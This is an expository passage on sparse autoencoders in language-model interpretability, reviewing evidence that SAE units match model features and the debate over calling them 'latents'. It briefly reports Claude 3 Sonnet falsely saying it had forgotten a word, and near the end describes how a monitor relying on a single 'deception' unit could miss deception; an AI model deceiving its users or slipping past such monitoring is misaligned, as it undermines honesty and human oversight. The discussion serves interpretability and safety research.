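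The problem is harder for a real SAE because the sums are only approximate, the SAE has to learn the directions along with the codes, and its encoder is too simple to find every sparse code. The proof also assumes that sparse features produced the activations, and nobody has a list of a language model's features to check the result against.

Supporters therefore argue from indirect signs. If a unit matches a feature, it should fire on one thing, not a mixture. Changing its value should change the model's behaviour in a way that fits what it fires on. A similar unit should turn up in other models likely to have learned the same feature. A unit could show any one of these signs by luck or because of a regularity in the text. The case is stronger if the same units show all three, because SAE training selects them only for sparse reconstruction.

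Most of the evidence comes from three studies of very different models.

| Study | Language model | Activations | Units per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | Residual stream | Mostly twice the width of the stream |
| Bricken and colleagues | A transformer with one layer | 512 MLP neurons | 512 to 131,072, mainly 4,096 |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Residual stream, middle layer | About 1 million, 4 million and 34 million |

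Templeton and colleagues published their study in May 2024, when it was unclear whether the method would work on anything larger than a small research model. Claude 3 Sonnet was then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model.

### Firing on one thing

Cunningham and colleagues compared their units with four other ways of choosing directions in the same residual stream. Two baselines used the stream's own coordinates and random directions. The other two methods were principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the values are as far as possible from a bell curve. For each method, the researchers took 150 directions, had GPT-4 describe the text on which each was active, and scored how well the description predicted the direction's activity on other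 text.

In the early layers of Pythia-70M, the SAE units scored far higher than the alternatives. By layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA, and in layer 5, the last layer, they had almost no advantage.

The early lead might have come partly from an unfair comparison. A PCA direction is active on every input to one side of a plane through the origin, whereas an SAE unit's bias keeps it inactive on most inputs. Cunningham and colleagues therefore tested versions of PCA and ICA limited to as many active directions per token as an SAE. Matching the number of active directions removed at most a small fraction of the difference.

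The decline in later layers is harder to interpret. SAEs may recover features less well there, which would count against the view. But the scoring may also contribute to the decline, because GPT-4 saw only the text on which a unit fired, and a unit near the output may make more sense in terms of the token it helps to predict. For example, one unit in the last layer fires on text inside parentheses and makes a closing parenthesis more likely, though this doesn't show that the other units in that layer are equally sensible.

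Bricken and colleagues had one of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, rate how interpretable SAE units and neurons were without knowing which were which. A polysemantic neuron can seem to have one meaning when judged only by the texts that activate it most, so Jermyn saw examples from the whole range of activity, divided into intervals. He scored 412 intervals from 162 units and neurons. The maximum score was 14 points: 3 for confidence in an interpretation, 5 for how well the active tokens fitted it, 3 for how well it fitted the tokens that the unit or neuron made more likely, and 3 for how specific it was.

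The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn couldn't form any hypothesis about it, while the median interval for the SAE units scored 12. The difference is very large, but it comes from one rater who had a stake in the result. It also concerns MLP neurons in a tiny model, so it doesn't show that units in a residual stream are equally clear.

For a few units, Bricken and colleagues could measure specificity without relying on anyone's judgement. One unit fires on Arabic script, which is easy to identify from the characters. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the unit was active. That share was 25% when the unit was barely active and 98% when its value was above 5. The unit did not fire on some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", on which another unit fired, but its activity still had a correlation of 0.74 with a simple test for Arabic script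 over 40 million tokens.

A dictionary might contain tidy units simply because text has tidy categories. To check this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each of the transformer's weight matrices, which destroyed what the model had learned, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Many of the new units fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as code, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for them. So the trained model contributes something beyond the categories in the text. But the single-token units show that some easily named units can appear even when the model has learned nothing.

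### The Golden Gate Bridge unit

Few concepts in a large model are as easy to define as a script. To measure specificity in Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, compare a unit's label with passages in which the unit was active. Opus used this scale:

| Score | How the passage relates to the label |
|---|---|
| 0 | The label is irrelevant to the whole passage |
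| 1 | The passage has a vague connection, or a connection only far from the marked text |
| 2 | The marked text has a loose connection, or the text near it is related |
| 3 | The label clearly identifies the marked text |

They applied the scale to about 1,000 activations for each of four units, which they had chosen because their labels were straightforward. One unit, from the largest dictionary, fires on the Golden Gate Bridge. The others fire on neuroscience, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. When the units were strongly active, Opus rated the text as highly consistent with the labels. Weaker activations were less specific. For example, the bridge unit also fired weakly on other bridges, monuments and nearby tourist attractions.

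This could mean that the model uses a smaller value when it is less confident, or when something is only related to the bridge. Both explanations fit the view that the unit is a feature. But Templeton and colleagues also suggest that the SAE may separate features imperfectly, that features may interfere with one another, or that the label may be slightly wrong. They worry less about weak activations because strong ones affect the model more. The test therefore supports the label well for high values of the unit but does not establish what low values mean.

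They had more trouble measuring sensitivity, which is how reliably the unit fires when the bridge is mentioned. As a basic check, they tested the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. The bridge unit had the highest average activity of any unit in every language tested.

The bridge unit also fired on photographs of the bridge. This is stronger evidence about the model than more text examples would be, because Templeton and colleagues had trained the SAE on text alone. That training could not have taught the unit to respond to pictures, so Sonnet itself must represent the words and the pictures in a partly similar way. However, some units fired on many images whatever they showed, so the researchers excluded units that also fired on a picture of Taylor Swift. The bridge unit then ranked first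 for the picture of the bridge.

Some units fire on more abstract things. One in the smallest dictionary fired almost continuously after the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in a short Python program. It also fired on similar mistakes in C and Scheme, so it wasn't specific to Python. It didn't fire on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it wasn't a unit for typing errors in general. It did fire on division by zero and on invalid input to a function. The description that best fits these results is a range of errors in code, though Templeton and colleagues suspect that many other units represent different kinds of error.

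The SAE does not seem to have merely copied neurons from earlier layers, which would have made these examples less interesting. In a random sample of units from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. The evidence also extends beyond the hand-picked examples, because when the researchers compared 100 random units with 100 random neurons, automated descriptions predicted the units' activity significantly better on average than the neurons'.

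### Changing a unit's value

A unit can fire on one thing without having any role in the model. It might reflect a pattern in the text that reaches the residual stream but that no later layer uses. Experiments that change a unit's value test whether it has a role. They have an advantage over descriptions of when the unit fires, because a basic SAE is trained only on activations, not on their effects on later layers, so training can't have fitted the unit to produce the expected effect.

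In Pythia-70M, Cunningham and colleagues found a unit that fires mainly on apostrophes. Removing its contribution from the stream mostly lowered the probability the model gave to "s", the letter that follows the apostrophe in "let's" and in possessives. Other units fired on the apostrophes in contractions like "I'll" and "don't".

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether a few units could account for a whole behaviour, using the indirect object task. In this task, a model completes a sentence such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the expected answer is "Bob". They replaced Bob with Vanessa, ran Pythia-410M on the new version, and saved the value of every unit at each token. They then ran the model on the original sentence and gave a set of units their saved values, using the edit described in the previous section. With the right units in the set,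 the model should behave as if it had read the Vanessa sentence. They measured this by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. A search algorithm used 50 examples of the task to choose the order in which to add units to the set.

At layer 11 of the model's 24, editing SAE units brought the predictions as close to the target as editing PCA directions did, with fewer changes and a smaller total edit. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty lacked this advantage, so sparsity itself seems to matter. But the sparser dictionaries could not bring the predictions as close to the target, even with many units changed, because they reconstructed the activations less accurately. The experiment shows that a behaviour can depend on relatively few units, but not that each of those units has a clear meaning, since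 the search selected them by their effect, not their labels.

In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, the effects are easier to see because a unit's output goes almost directly into the scores for the next token. The Arabic unit raises the scores of Arabic characters, and setting it to zero made the model worse at predicting them. To test units in general, they gave a language model a description of when a unit fires and asked which tokens the unit would make more likely. The answers were right 74% of the time for SAE units and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. So knowing when an SAE unit fires usually helps predict its effect, although about a quarter of the answers for these units were wrong.

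In the best-known steering experiment, Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge unit, holding it at ten times its highest observed value regardless of the text. Sonnet then began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They had labelled the unit from texts in which it was active, so its effect in a conversation where it would normally be off was a new test of the label. The experiment shows that the direction leads to output about the bridge, but it is weaker evidence of what the unit does at ordinary values, because ten times the maximum is far outside the normal range.

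The code-error unit had more varied effects. At three times its maximum, it made Sonnet predict an error message for a correct program. At minus five times its maximum, it made Sonnet predict the output a faulty program would have given without the bug. With a small change to the prompt, Sonnet instead rewrote the program correctly. Another unit fires on the names of functions that add numbers, including functions that add by calling another function. When Templeton and colleagues clamped this unit to a high value and asked for the result of a function that multiplied 1 by 2, Sonnet answered 3 and explained that the function returned a sum.

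An effect that matches a unit's label doesn't prove that the model normally uses the unit for that purpose. In one experiment, researchers told Sonnet to forget a word, and it falsely responded that it had. Clamping a unit for inner conflict produced a response that revealed the word and explained that Sonnet couldn't forget it. Clamping a different unit, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer. Clamping different units can therefore lead to the same behaviour, so success with one doesn't identify the cause of the original answer.

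Switching off units that are active at their natural values avoids this problem. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which should end with "Sacramento". They set each active unit to zero in turn and measured how much Sonnet's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" changed. The five units with the largest effects fire on Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. These look like the steps needed to answer the question. They were not all among the most active units, since the Lakers unit ranked 70th by activity and the California unit 97th.

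When the researchers instead asked about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers units still had large effects, but the California and Los Angeles units did not. This is probably the most persuasive result in the study, because the units mattered only when the question required them. Templeton and colleagues admit that they partly cherry-picked the example. For some other prompts, the units with the largest effects mostly related to the model's input or output and revealed no interesting intermediate steps.

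### Similar units in other models

If models learn features because they help to predict text, two models trained on similar text should share many of them. Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer transformer on the same dataset from a different random starting point, then trained an SAE on it. The second dictionary also had an Arabic unit, and its activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first Arabic unit. For the typical unit in the first dictionary, the closest match in the second had a correlation of 0.72. For neurons, the figure was 0.46.

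Bricken and colleagues took this as a sign that the units have "some existence beyond individual models", but recognised that SAE training might produce the same artefact each time. Their two transformers had the same design and training data, so they called this the most minimal version of universality one could hope for. They also found looser similarities with earlier work on other models, including neurons for base64 (a way of writing data as text) and units that detect German. These similarities make a coincidence less likely, but a category common in the data could produce similar units in several models even if those models process it differently.

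More recently, *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) compared models that differ much more. It trained one dictionary for four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder directions, but all four share the same list of units. A unit that fires for one model on a stretch of text should also fire for the others on that stretch. The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, slightly less than the 83.1% explained by separate SAEs.

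The activity of its units was also 1.8 times as strongly correlated across models as the activity of units from separate SAEs, which the researchers matched afterwards. Part of this agreement comes from the training, which rewards each model's code for reconstructing the other models' activations. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that some of their measures may reflect this training objective, and claim only that such a dictionary can be learned for these models.

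They also froze the shared units and trained a new encoder and decoder to connect further models to them. These reconstructed activations nearly as well as dedicated SAEs. This result is harder to attribute to joint training, because the added models played no part in forming the list of units. Comparing separately trained SAEs would be a stricter test, because nothing in their training rewards agreement. Ognev and colleagues note that the units of such SAEs match only in part.

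### How many features a dictionary finds

If a model has a fixed set of features, a dictionary that is too small must miss some. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found units for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary. To see what determines whether a concept gets a unit, they took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four groups: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They compared how often each concept's name appeared in text with whether each dictionary had a unit for it.

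Common concepts usually had units and rare ones usually didn't, with a similar cut-off in all four groups. A concept had an even chance of having a unit when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live units. For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million live units, that was a little less than one mention per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live units.

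This pattern is what one would expect if Sonnet had a long list of features and each dictionary captured the most common ones first. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) derives the same order mathematically from the assumption that sparse features exist as directions. But an SAE might also form units for whatever comes up most often in its own training text, even if the model has no fixed list of features. Templeton and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of frequencies in Sonnet's training data from the effect of frequencies in the SAE's, because the two sets of text were very similar.

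The reconstruction can contain information about a concept that has no unit of its own. For example, units for large cities that aren't capitals and for places in New York state could together identify New York City. This makes features harder to count, because a concept without its own unit may be a combination of features or may have a feature that the SAE missed.

Bricken and colleagues suggest that there is an ideal set of features, which dictionary learning would return if the dictionary had unlimited size. Features with similar effects would lie close together, so a small dictionary would cover a group of them with one broad unit. In their smallest dictionary, one unit fires on "the" in mathematical writing and makes the model more likely to predict words such as "denominator" and "theorem". A larger dictionary has a narrower unit for machine learning, which makes "dataset" and "classifier"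 more likely. On this account, both dictionaries describe the same features at different levels of detail, and researchers don't need to know the exact number of features in advance.

Templeton and colleagues thought their dictionaries probably had orders of magnitude fewer features than Sonnet itself. They estimated that finding all the features in every layer would take much more computation than training the model. A supporter of the view can therefore attribute incomplete dictionaries to limited computation, but that explanation also makes the view hard to test by looking for a complete list of features.

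### What the word "feature" assumes

Calling the units "features" can make the view that they are the model's features seem more settled than it is. Templeton and colleagues first use "feature" for a meaningful concept that a network represents as a direction. They then use the same word for the SAE's hidden units. This second use is only a choice of name, so it needs no evidence, and even a unit that fired at random would count as a feature. In this sense, "We found a Golden Gate Bridge feature" means only that the dictionary has a unit that fires on the bridge, which even someone who thinks the unit is an artifact of the SAE could accept.

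Templeton and colleagues start from the linear representation and superposition hypotheses, which are their reason for expecting a sparse dictionary to be informative. Their choice of method therefore rests on more assumptions than the stipulation, which doesn't require that every unit match something in Sonnet, that each unit have a single meaning, or that the dictionary be complete.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* sometimes merges the two meanings of "feature". It says that the researchers have not found all the features that exist in Sonnet, which implies that the features belong to the model and the SAE units are a sample of them. It immediately questions whether this is "even the right frame". The abstract of the version posted to arXiv in May 2026 says that the researchers lack rigorous methods for judging whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations.

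Their main difficulty is that nobody knows which features a real model has. They train an SAE to be accurate and sparse, but neither is quite what they want, and they have no principled way to decide how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. They also believe shrinkage significantly harms the results. A feature may be spread over several layers, so an SAE in the middle of the model can miss the part that later layers add. They consider superposition a useful theory that still needs much more testing, and think some features may be many-dimensional shapes that no single direction can represent.

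Bricken and colleagues ask whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", but they don't take a side. Their results made them more confident in some version of superposition, though they thought a model might have no definite number of features.

Cunningham and colleagues came closest to stating the view outright, but they also reported some evidence against a simple version of it. As they increased the sparsity penalty, the SAE's accuracy fell smoothly. If activations consisted of a definite set of features, one might expect accuracy to fall sharply once an SAE had too few active units to represent them. They took the smooth decline as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into sparse parts, though they thought many more experiments were needed to confirm it.

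## The view that the units should be called latents

One can accept every result about the Arabic and Golden Gate Bridge units and still object to calling them features. Researchers who object usually call an SAE's hidden units latents, a common term for the internal variables of an autoencoder, and keep "feature" for what the language model itself represents. In this usage, a latent may match one of the model's features, part of one, a mixture of several, or nothing in the model.

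*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) adopted the term *latents* for Google DeepMind's interpretability team, but explained the choice only in a sentence and a footnote. Lewis Smith, a member of the team, argued for it soon afterwards in a forum post, *‘Feature’ is overloaded terminology*.

### One word for three things

Smith complains that interpretability researchers use "feature" for a property of the input, such as being in English, for the pattern of activity with which a network represents that property, and for an element of an SAE's dictionary. Researchers have to test whether the dictionary elements match the network's representations, but a shared name can make the match seem true by definition. Smith says this usage is sloppy at best and at worst begs the question of whether SAE units are interpretable or useful.

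He would keep "feature" for properties and representations and use "SAE latent" for dictionary elements. One could then write that a model represents the Golden Gate Bridge along a direction, and that an SAE latent recovers this representation well. The first claim could be true even if the second were false.

The shared name also hides how much the linear representation hypothesis assumes. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith considers it well supported that networks represent some or many of their features linearly, as single elements, but much more speculative that they represent nearly all of them this way. An SAE rewrites every activation as a sum of its units plus an error, so calling the units features makes the speculative claim look trivially true.

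Smith uses numbers as an example. One question is whether a model has a localised representation of numbers and, if so, where it is, how many dimensions it uses and whether it has a geometric structure. A separate question is whether a particular SAE has a latent that describes this representation well, and the answer can differ between SAEs.

The answers can differ, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model represents the last digit of a number as one of ten points evenly spaced around a circle, in two dimensions of the residual stream. The digit 0 is at (1, 0), and each further digit is another 36 degrees around. An SAE has ten units whose encoder and decoder directions point at the ten digits, each with a JumpReLU threshold of 0.9. On a number ending in 7, the unit for 7 has a reading of 1 and fires. The units for 6 and 8 have readings of 0.81, the cosine of 36 degrees, so they stay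 off, as do all the others.

This SAE reconstructs every digit exactly with one active unit, and a person could easily label all ten units. But the labels don't show that the digits lie on a circle, with 7 between 6 and 8, and 9 next to 0. The model might add 1 by rotating the vector 36 degrees, and someone who had read only the labels wouldn't guess this. A researcher could correctly say that the model has one feature for last digits, meaning the circle, or ten, meaning the units.

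### Units and features that do not match

The circle is a feature spread over ten units. Bricken and colleagues found a smaller case in a real model, where one unit fired on most Arabic script and another on the prefix "al-". *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) describes an idealised version in which several units in one SAE share a single direction and divide among themselves the inputs on which one unit in another SAE fires. The narrower units match the broad one only when taken together. The question in the paper's title would make little sense if the latents were also called features.

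A feature can also lack a unit. Claude 3 Sonnet could name London boroughs that had no unit in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary. To test for such gaps, Gao and colleagues collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks for properties they expected a good SAE to capture, such as sentiment or the language of a text. For each task, they found the SAE unit whose reading best predicted the answer. These units predicted the answers better than the best single coordinates of the residual stream. For GPT-4, the predictions improved throughout SAE training, although that training never used the answers.

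A poor score on one of these tasks could mean that the SAE missed a feature or that the model never had it. Gao and colleagues recognise that the test depends on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

Conversely, an SAE can have a unit that corresponds to no feature of the model. Stefan Heimersheim, in the forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features ...*, imagines a language model trained on text that excludes Wikipedia, and an SAE trained on that model's activations on text that includes Wikipedia. He expects the SAE to form units for things like Wikipedia's citation syntax, because such units help it compress the activations. But the model's training data did not contain that syntax, so the model has no direction dedicated to it.

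This is a thought experiment, and the model might still represent the syntax by combining features it learned elsewhere, such as brackets and dates. Something similar did happen with Bricken and colleagues' shuffled transformer, whose SAE had units for single tokens although the model had learned nothing. Heimersheim points out that training the SAE and the model on the same text wouldn't guarantee a match either, because a concept can be common in the text without the model using it.

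### What would count as a feature

Heimersheim wants a feature to be a property of the model's weights that people can recognise without the full dataset. The small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* meet this requirement, because their weights visibly line up with the directions of their features. For language models he proposes a test. Someone receives five real SAE directions and five invented ones with similar properties, and has to tell them apart without the dataset, though they may use a single prompt. A person who knew that five were real would have a 1 in 252 chance of guessing them all correctly.

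There is some theoretical reason to think people could pass the test. In toy models that compute with features in superposition, the network seems to treat feature directions specially, for example by correcting small errors in their values. An advantage of Heimersheim's definition is that it excludes units that reflect only the text. However, a genuine feature could fail the test only because nobody yet knows how to read it from the weights.

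Other definitions start from the input. *Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage and colleagues, considers three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, so a mixture such as "cat plus car" would count as much as "cat" does. The second requires a property that people understand, which would exclude, for example, a chemical structure that the protein-folding model AlphaFold had discovered before any chemist. The third, which the paper uses, defines a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. Elhage and colleagues admitted that this was slightly circular and thought it important not to settle on a definition too early. The third definition is also hard to apply to an SAE unit, because the evidence would have to come from a larger model than the one under study.

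*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which cannot be disentangled into simpler factors. By this definition, a unit that a larger dictionary splits into several is not a feature. To be confident that a unit is a feature, researchers would have to rule out every further split.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists can treat the firing of a neuron as a single event or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither description is the only real one, and which is more useful depends on what they want to explain. If the same is true of networks, the question of whether a latent matches a feature has no answer until researchers choose a level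 of description. This is a problem for both sides of the dispute over names, because Smith's usage also assumes that the model has features for latents to match.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives a definition that is easier to test. A feature is a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and has a causal effect on whether the concept is present or expressed. The structure can be a curved surface as well as a direction, so the circle of digits would qualify. Barez and colleagues treat SAEs and similar methods as approximations, and warn that a direction that changes how likely a model is to refuse requests may be only one of several structures involved in refusal.

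Their definition is more permissive than Heimersheim's. If adding the Wikipedia unit's direction made the model write something like a citation, the unit might count as a feature under their definition, although Heimersheim would reject it.

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) do the opposite of Smith and use "feature" for the SAE's activations. They define a feature as one of the numbers used to represent an input, which in an SAE is the activation of one hidden unit. They define a concept as a quality, described in words, that an input may or may not have. A feature is interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept.

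Like *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Peng and colleagues define hidden units as features, but they use a separate word for what people understand. Researchers therefore still have to show that a unit is interpretable, which largely avoids the circularity that worries Smith.

However, the scheme has no separate word for the model's own representation of a concept. Peng and colleagues discuss using SAEs to find concepts that predict how many people engage with a news headline. The conclusion is about headlines, so it doesn't matter whether the model uses the units. They also discuss using SAEs to find which concepts a model represents while it adds numbers, which requires distinguishing the units from the model's own representations.

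### Use and error

Philosophers who study representation usually separate the vehicle, the internal state that carries the information, from the content, what that state represents. Williams and colleagues argue that the term "feature" confuses the two. For example, whether a model represents real-world causes or only patterns of words is a question about content, while whether it uses single neurons or other directions to do so is a question about vehicles.

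An SAE unit at most measures one of the language model's vehicles, and is not itself a content or, strictly, a vehicle of the model. The SAE computes the unit's value from an activation, and in normal operation the language model never receives that value, though its later layers can use the part of the residual stream the unit responds to. This difference between measuring a vehicle and being one supports Smith's separation even for a unit that measures its vehicle perfectly.

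Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be capable of misrepresenting the property. In one of her examples, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher might suggest that BERT misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb, but this explains the mistake only if some internal state normally tracks parts of speech, later layers use that state, and it was wrong in this case.

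The possibility of error matters for SAE units because many fire on things outside their labels. The Golden Gate Bridge unit fires weakly on other bridges. It might represent the Golden Gate and be partly wrong about those bridges, or it might correctly represent something broader, such as famous bridges. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. A state that occurs in response to both A and B could represent A and sometimes be wrong, or represent "A or B" and always be right.

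*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies the problem to machine learning and argues that a representation's function depends partly on the parts of the system that use it. Examples of text on which a unit fires can't show whether any of those firings is an error, because a researcher can always widen the label to cover the odd cases, but the model's later processing might. For example, if the unit fired on San Francisco's Bay Bridge and later layers then predicted facts true only of the Golden Gate Bridge, the firing would look like an error.

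*Use and usability* (2026), which compares ideas of representation across several sciences, makes the related point that information an experimenter could decode from one brain area may not count as a representation if no other part of the system receives it. According to the forum dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, most interpretability research does not deal with misrepresentation.

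Not all philosophers accept Harding's third criterion. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else. A driver who stays on the highways will do as well with this map as with a perfect one. A driver who reads an accurate map back to front will reliably get lost. So whether a representation is correct doesn't by itself explain why its user succeeds or fails.

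In Yetman's own account, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables behaviour that holds up under small changes in circumstances, and the state helps cause that behaviour. He does not claim that all four conditions are necessary. The Toronto map also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nothing the driver does depends on that information.

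The Arabic unit meets these standards fairly well. Its activity tracks the script closely, and the model predicted Arabic worse without it, which suggests that the model uses what the unit measures. Researchers who have looked only at the texts on which a unit fires have checked just the condition about information, which almost any unit meets to some degree.

### Objections to the new word

A practical objection to "latent" is that "feature" is already established. Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge that earlier papers, including some by their own team, normally used "feature" both for SAE units and for what the language model represents. Researchers have also used the word to form other terms, such as "feature splitting" and "feature absorption". Anyone who searches only for "latent" will miss much of the literature.

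Readers can often tell the two senses apart, as defenders of the older usage can point out. For example, "a dictionary with 16 million features" can only mean one with 16 million units. But "the model has a deception feature" could describe a unit or a discovery about the model, and Templeton and colleagues sometimes moved between the two senses after carefully introducing them. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's researchers, who acknowledge a sharp distinction between extracted features and concepts people can understand, but whose approach seems to rely on the two matching.

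The word "latent" is ambiguous too. The abstract of *Gemma Scope* uses "latent representations" for the language model's own activations, and Gao and colleagues refer in one place to a "residual stream latent". Lieberum and colleagues define latents as the directions in the dictionary, but count how many are active on a token. A direction is the same for every token, so here "latent" must mean a unit's value or the whole unit. Suvorikova and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by defining a latent as a unit's activation and its decoder direction together.

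In some fields, "latent" suggests the opposite of what Smith intends. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning, presupposes "ground-truth latent factors" that generate the data. A reader from that field could take the word "latent" to imply that an SAE unit is real.

Smith thought "atom" would also do, and that making the distinction mattered more than the name. Another reader objected that the units aren't atomic, since larger dictionaries split them.

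Renaming SAE units would not resolve the genuine disagreement among researchers about the right level of analysis. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* attributes the ambiguity of "feature" to this disagreement, and lists neurons, directions and nodes in a circuit among the things that researchers call features.

### What researchers write

Usage has been mixed from the start. In June 2024, two months before *Gemma Scope*, Gao and colleagues mostly used "latent" for an SAE unit and "feature" for what the unit was meant to recover, but the caption to one example calls a unit "a feature with precision = 0.97". *Gemma Scope* also mixes the terms, defining latents in its second section but counting more than 30 million "learned features" in its introduction.

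In 2026 many authors still preferred the older term, "features". He et al. announced "millions of interpretable features" in June, and *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) used the term in its title in August. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), also from August, uses both "lost features" and "lost latents" for units that stop firing when an input is reworded without changing its meaning.

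In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) call the units "sparse autoencoder features" in the main text and latents in an appendix. They explain in the appendix that they call circuits made of latents "feature circuits" because people commonly interpret latents as features the model uses. They did not design their experiments to test that interpretation.

By November 2026 some papers defined their terms carefully but did not always follow those definitions. Suvorikova and colleagues define a latent as a learned component of the SAE, and a feature as a property of the model's representations or behaviour that latents may capture. Yet when they assign a weight to each latent, they call the result a "feature measure". The survey by Barez and colleagues has a section titled "Dead Features". Dead features are units that never activate, so they can't predict a concept or affect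 the model's behaviour, and they don't meet the survey's definition of a feature.

These examples show that the distinction has spread without displacing the older term, and that authors who know about it still sometimes call the units "features". They don't show how common each usage is.

### Conclusions that depend on the word

Most measurements do not depend on whether a unit is called a "feature" or a "latent". These include L0, variance explained, the proportion of a unit's activity that falls on Arabic script, and the effect of clamping a unit. The name also matters little to someone who uses SAE units only as convenient tools for describing or steering activations. Heimersheim accepts that such a person need not show that the units match anything in the model.

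The name matters more when researchers draw conclusions about the model. An SAE with 12 million working units does not show that the language model has at least 12 million features, because several units may share one feature and others may match none. Training an SAE does not change the language model, so the model's features stay the same however large the dictionary becomes. The term "feature splitting" suggests that something in the model divides, but only the SAE's units change. The same is true of "feature absorption", in which a general unit fails to fire because a more specific one has taken over its contribution.

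The greatest risk comes when people rely on a unit being inactive. Heimersheim imagines an SAE trained on a language model playing the strategy games Civilization and Risk. One unit seems to represent strategic deception, but the model has no feature for deception. Its deceptive moves come from a more general feature for power dynamics, and in these two games they happened to cluster along one direction. A monitor that checked only this unit would miss deception that came from the general feature in other settings.

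"The deception feature is off" seems to imply that the model is not being deceptive, but that follows only if someone has shown that the unit responds to deception wherever the model engages in it. "The latent is off" avoids this implication, though "the deception latent is off" could still lead readers to the same mistake, because much of the false assurance comes from the word "deception".

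## The view that the units belong to the autoencoder and not to the model

In Heimersheim's example, the unit for strategic deception existed only in the SAE. Some researchers suspect that many units are like this. They think an SAE summarises the activations it receives, while the language model computes with something else. They can accept that the Golden Gate Bridge unit fires on the bridge and that clamping it changes what Claude writes, but they doubt that the model has a part corresponding to the unit.

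There are two independent arguments for this view. One is that training for sparsity can produce units that describe the data well but play no role in the model's computation. The other is that the model's own neurons are interpretable after all, so researchers don't need a substitute for them.

### A model that draws animals

A thought experiment from forum debates about SAEs shows how a sensible unit could have no counterpart in the model. In it, a transformer draws any animal the user asks for. Its first thirty layers interpret the request and summarise it in about fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length. The next thirty layers turn these numbers into a picture by purely geometric steps, without computing with a concept such as "giraffe".

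Suppose someone trains an SAE on the residual stream in the second half, using requests for far more than fifty kinds of animal. The SAE might well form one unit for giraffes and another for elephants. With a larger dictionary, it might add one for fat giraffes.

The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the fifty variables have perpendicular directions of length 1, and a giraffe has the value 1 on each of them. With one unit per variable, the SAE needs fifty active units, whose values add up to 50. With a giraffe unit, it needs only one, whose value is the length of the whole vector, √50, or about 7.1. Both codes reconstruct the activation exactly, but the L1 penalty for the giraffe unit is about one-seventh as large. A TopK SAE with k = 32 couldn't use the fifty-unit code because it allows at most 32 active units.

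The fifty variables are useful to the model because they can vary independently and all matter at once, like the temperature and volume of a gas. Setting them to suitable values would make the model draw a unicorn, even if its training data contained none. A dictionary of known animals does not reveal this ability, and an SAE trained for sparsity tends to miss the variables that explain it.

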